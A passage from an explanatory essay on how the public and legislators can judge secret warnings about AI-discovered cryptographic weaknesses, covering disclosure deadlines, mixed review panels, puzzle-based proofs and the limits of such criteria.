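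- Who has reviewed the evidence, and whether any reviewer was free to disagree. The US agencies assessed the discoveries together with the technology companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Those companies know the most about the discoveries, but they also have an interest in how serious people think they are.
- When they will say more. A date turns "trust us" into a promise that people can check.

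An invented agency could have written:

> We have high confidence that this weakness is real. Two companies found it separately. Nine cryptographers, four of them from outside government, have seen the full method, and all nine agree that it works. We know of no attack that uses it. We will name the affected systems by June 30, or earlier if attacks begin.

An attacker would learn little from this except the deadline, while the public would learn how many people could contradict the agency. That number matters because a false claim is harder to keep up when four outsiders know the truth.

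Legislators can also review the evidence behind a warning. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked on November 30 for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies about AI's ability to break encryption. Few legislators can judge a cryptographic method, so such a briefing would be most useful if they brought their own expert.

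An agency that issues a warning can sometimes prove that it has a secret ability without revealing its method. For example, outsiders could set a puzzle that can be solved only by breaking a certain cryptographic algorithm, and the agency could publish the answer. This works only if the weakness can already be exploited in practice, and attackers would learn which algorithm to study.

Until officials say more, we can look for clues in what they do. If the weakness were severe and easy to exploit, we would expect Britain to bring its deadlines forward, but the NCSC repeated its existing target of January 1, 2031 for the highest-priority upgrades and recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The Americans are moving faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms,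 though it gave no dates. If that timetable retires one algorithm years before similar ones, people will be able to make a good guess at what the companies found.

Organisations do not have to wait for that. They already needed to replace these systems because of quantum computers, so the secret discovery only has to justify replacing them sooner. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify shutting down a company or switching off a payment system.

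### When the criteria conflict

Disclosure often conflicts with safety. If Anthropic had published the unfixed flaws that Mythos Preview found, its warning would have met the criteria better, but publication would have done more harm. A receiver can reasonably accept a delay in disclosure if the sender explains it and the delay has an end.

Excluding everyone with a stake from a review would leave reviewers who understand the problem less well. The people best able to judge an attack on lattice encryption include those who have spent years building that encryption, and the people who know most about a new model work for the company that sells it. A mixed panel that declares its interests and publishes its reasoning is usually better, because readers can then check the argument even if they distrust a reviewer.

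Review also takes time. The cryptographers could spend two weeks on the lattice papers because nobody could use the attack. When someone is already breaking into hospitals, it would be wrong for the sender to wait two weeks for an outside opinion. An urgent warning can meet fewer criteria at first, as long as the sender asks for an easy, reversible step and supplies the evidence later.

It is also hard for a developer to treat its own model and a rival's equally, because it can test its own with the safeguards off and read the internal logs, but has only a customer's access to the rival's. Its report will therefore nearly always contain more bad news about its own model. A reader who compared companies by the number of dangers they reported would give the worst rating to the company that had searched most thoroughly.

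The review panel wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help readers judge warnings, because a failed attack is reassuring only if someone tried hard. If a model would break a weak system within 1,000 hours 90% of the time, a failure after 1,000 hours is strong evidence that the system is sound, but a failure after an afternoon is almost no evidence. When companies publish only their successes, nobody else can tell which systems they tested and could not break.

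Even a warning that meets nearly all the criteria may be false. Chen's 2024 paper made a precise claim, set out its method in full and compared it with earlier work. Chen had nothing obvious to sell and acknowledged the error once others had found it. For eight days a careful reader had good reason to worry about lattice encryption, even though the claim was wrong. The criteria measure how much support a sender has given for a claim. More support makes the claim more likely to be true, but someone still has to check the proof to find an error in it.
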